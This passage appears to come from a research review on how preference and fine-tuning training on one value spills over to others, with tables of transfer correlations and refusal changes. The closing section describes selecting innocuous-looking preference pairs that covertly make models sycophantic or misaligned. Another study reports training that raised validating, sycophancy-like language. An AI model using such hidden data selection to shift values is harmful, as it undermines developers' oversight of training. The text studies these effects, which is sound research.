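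The researchers also trained the base models with SFT on 5,000 synthetic examples per value, written by a model with instructions to put that value above everything else. Across the four models and two methods, the trained value's average G ranged from 0.26 to 0.42, and untrained values always moved less. The pattern of transfer differed more between the methods than between the models:

| Comparison | Correlation between transfer scores |
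|---|---|
| Two models, both trained with DPO | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Two models, both trained with SFT | 0.87 to 0.94 |
| The same model, trained with DPO and with SFT | 0.60 to 0.69 |

The researchers see the overall similarity as evidence that different models share a "space" of values. However, all four models trained with DPO learned from the same pairs. Two versions of the same Olmo model also resemble each other less than an Olmo and a Qwen model do, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the pattern came mainly from how a model represents values. The training data and method probably explain much of the similarity.

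### Predicting transfer from activations

To predict these effects before training, the researchers had each base model write answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gives a vector for that value. They then checked whether training on one value raised another more when the two values had similar vectors.

The best activation-based measures had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the transfer scores. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05, so developers can't tell from a constitution's wording which of its values will affect each other in training. Comparing the text of the example answers predicted the scores much better than comparing descriptions, though not as well as comparing activations.

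Similarity between values could not predict transfer perfectly, because it is the same in both directions while transfer can differ by direction. For example, training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. This asymmetry limits the correlation for any similarity measure of this kind to about 0.89. Even so, a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in ranks.

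### Related values or a shared manner

Training a model on one value could change others because the model's standards are connected, so that strengthening one strengthens related ones. It could also change how the model scores on other values by altering its style. If preference pairs selected for honest feedback make a model blunter, it will score higher on every value that bluntness serves and lower on those that call for caution.

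The prediction result fits both explanations, since activations carry information about tone and length as well as priorities. Two blunt answers will have similar activations whatever their purpose. Comparing the text alone also works, which suggests that some of the useful information is in surface features of the text.

The scenarios provide some evidence that training changes more than style, because the judge scores which action a reply takes. But this evidence is weak for the listed values that are themselves about padding, caveats or tone.

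A single manner learned in every run can't explain the whole pattern either. The researchers adjusted for how each value typically moved across runs, then grouped the trained values by how similar their activations were. Values in the same group still had more similar effects on other values than random groupings would predict, by 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations for the models trained with DPO. Several different manners could still produce this result. A swap like the one in the Deep Value Benchmark, using blunt but flattering answers and gentle but truthful ones, would separate manner from value. So would extra DPO runs on pairs that differ only in tone.

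The researchers also tested whether similarity between values predicts robustness under pressure. They trained the SFT-only Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values, with 2,000 pairs per value. They then repeated the "Tell me more" test from character training, with an earlier reply that violated the trained values, and checked whether the model returned to them. Models trained on values with more similar activation vectors returned to them more often, with a correlation of 0.43 after adjusting for how well they followed the values normally. The correlation with similarity between the values' descriptions was 0.12, which could be chance.

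Surviving contrary text is one sign of a value, and here the model had to change what it did, not just how it sounded. But training on six similar values also gives the model 12,000 pairs that push in much the same direction, and a strongly trained habit of style would survive too. The experiment compared trained models with one another, so it doesn't show that DPO made any of them more resistant to contrary text than they were before training.

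### What changes in released instruct models

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to aligned checkpoints as well. They selected preference pairs for 15 values from four public datasets and reversed the label wherever the rejected answer was the one that expressed the value. They trained three base models, two SFT-only models and three released instruct models, then had all eight write answers on 212 political issues. A Mistral model listed the values in each answer. The table shows how often the target value appeared, averaged over the 15 values.

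| Starting model | Untrained | DPO alone | Prompt alone | Prompt and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1.4% | 8.8% | 1.2% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT-only | 3.0% | 4.1% | 33.8% | 38.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 2.8% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B, instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% | 53.8% | 56.4% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, instruct | 2.8% | 4.5% | 42.9% | 48.8% |

DPO alone barely changed the instruct models, while asking for the value in a system prompt had a large effect. But the training updated only a small adapter of rank 4, and a lower β led to much more change. With both the prompt and DPO, fairness appeared in 47% of answers at β = 0.1 and 82% at β = 0.01, averaged over all eight models. The exact percentages are uncertain because the paper's averages by value and by model disagree for what should be the same runs. The larger change at lower β fits the usual interpretation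 of β, not the one in *Value Drifts*.

Related values rose together. Models trained and prompted for creativity also expressed innovation, and those trained and prompted for justice also expressed fairness. When the target was deception, the SFT-only and instruct models mostly expressed transparency and accountability instead, so their earlier tuning seems to have prevailed. However, expressing a value is weak evidence of holding it, and the value labels may partly reflect the models' vocabulary.

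Training on each of the 15 values made the models more empathetic and more validating towards the user, on a benchmark of human-like language. This is the study's best evidence for a shared manner, because there is no obvious reason why training for privacy or legality would have this effect. Arora and colleagues describe the models as more sycophantic, but they measured validating language, not agreement with false claims. A model can validate a user while correcting them, so this result alone shows only a change of style.

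Models' decisions about harmful requests also changed. They refused more often when the target value was empathy, honesty or legality, and less often when it was violence or deception. Refusals fell most when the target was creativity. This may be because an answer to a harmful request usually has to comply to be creative, so the selected pairs also rewarded compliance. These tests combined training with a system prompt, so they don't isolate the effect of DPO.

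### Training on survey answers

The studies so far train models on examples of behaviour. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on survey answers and tested whether their behaviour also changed. The survey has 594 statements, rated from 1 to 6, covering ten basic values such as security, achievement and conformity. For each value, they used SFT to make a model rate that value's statements 1 while keeping its other ratings the same. They trained a control model in the same way, but with all its ratings unchanged. They used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models from the Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 families, but did not specify whether these were base or instruct versions.

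On new statements, the target value's rating fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average, while ratings of other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6. The main test of behaviour used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, the writer has just got out of debt and refuses a struggling friend a large loan. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the writer.

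The score adds the probability that moves to the expected verdict and subtracts any that moves to the opposite one, with half credit for the remaining option. If 10 percentage points move directly from one verdict to its opposite, the gain is 20. These are the averages over the seven values with enough posts:

| Model | SFT on ratings | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | −3.6 |
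| Qwen3 8B | 18.5 | 0.3 |

Even the largest gain is equivalent to a shift of only about 9 percentage points from one verdict to its opposite. But the models were trained only on numerical answers to a questionnaire, so a habit of phrasing can't easily explain the change in their moral judgements.

The training also changed the models' choices in text adventure games. All three models scored fewer points after being trained to rate achievement low, even though they were still instructed to maximize points. Training them to rate power low had mixed effects. Nie and colleagues suggest this is because the survey mostly measures power as legitimate influence and recognition, whereas the games measure harmful power-seeking.

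Conformity is a clear case of survey answers changing without the expected change in behaviour. Its ratings fell by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but the verdicts moved slightly the wrong way in all three models. Many of its statements describe restraint, such as following an organization's rules. When the researchers reworded them as things a person actively does, the gain became positive in every model. Rewording statements about universalism (concern for fairness and for all people) as restraint turned Qwen's gain of 14.6 into a loss of 11.8. The effect should depend less on phrasing if the models had connected these values to their judgements, so training on the surveys probably taught them something narrower than the values the surveys name.

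DPO's poor result is weak evidence that it is worse at changing values. Its training pairs each matched a statement endorsing a value with one opposing it. The opposing statement was chosen for the target value, but the endorsing statement was chosen for the other nine. Most pairs therefore rewarded endorsement, and because DPO learns every average difference between chosen and rejected statements, this could have cancelled the intended effect. The paper also gives no survey ratings for the DPO models, so DPO may have failed to change even the trained answers.

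### Values hidden in unrelated pairs

OLMo 3 picked up sycophancy during DPO, which suggested that preference data can change behaviour that no individual pair seems to be about. Research on "subliminal learning" found an early example of such hidden transfer in SFT. A model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers can come to prefer cats. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) extended the idea to existing preference datasets with logit-linear selection, a method that keeps the pairs whose labels agree best with the preferences of a model prompted to have a given trait.

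*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used this method to select pairs from Tulu 2.5, a public preference collection. DPO on the selected pairs made released instruct models more sycophantic or more misaligned than DPO on random pairs did. The effect also appeared in models other than the one used to select the data. This is direct evidence that a slight tendency recurring across thousands of preference pairs can change an aligned model's priorities, even when the pairs appear unrelated to those priorities.

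The researchers could also identify the hidden trait before training. They kept the model's weights fixed and replaced the system prompt with numerical inputs, which they optimized until the model's preferences matched the data. They then asked the model to put those inputs into words and kept the wording that best fitted the data. The resulting prompts described the trait, even when a different model had selected the pairs. Developers could use this method to find value gaps that sorting pairs by topic would miss.

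These pairs were deliberately selected, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary conversations carry their raters' opinions into unrelated subjects. Finding no such effect in one training run wouldn't show that the data can't produce one, either. In the experiments with number sequences, Hu and colleagues recovered the teacher's favourite animal even from data that had left the student's preferences unchanged. The preference appeared when they trained only the student's token embeddings or added extra tokens to its system prompt.
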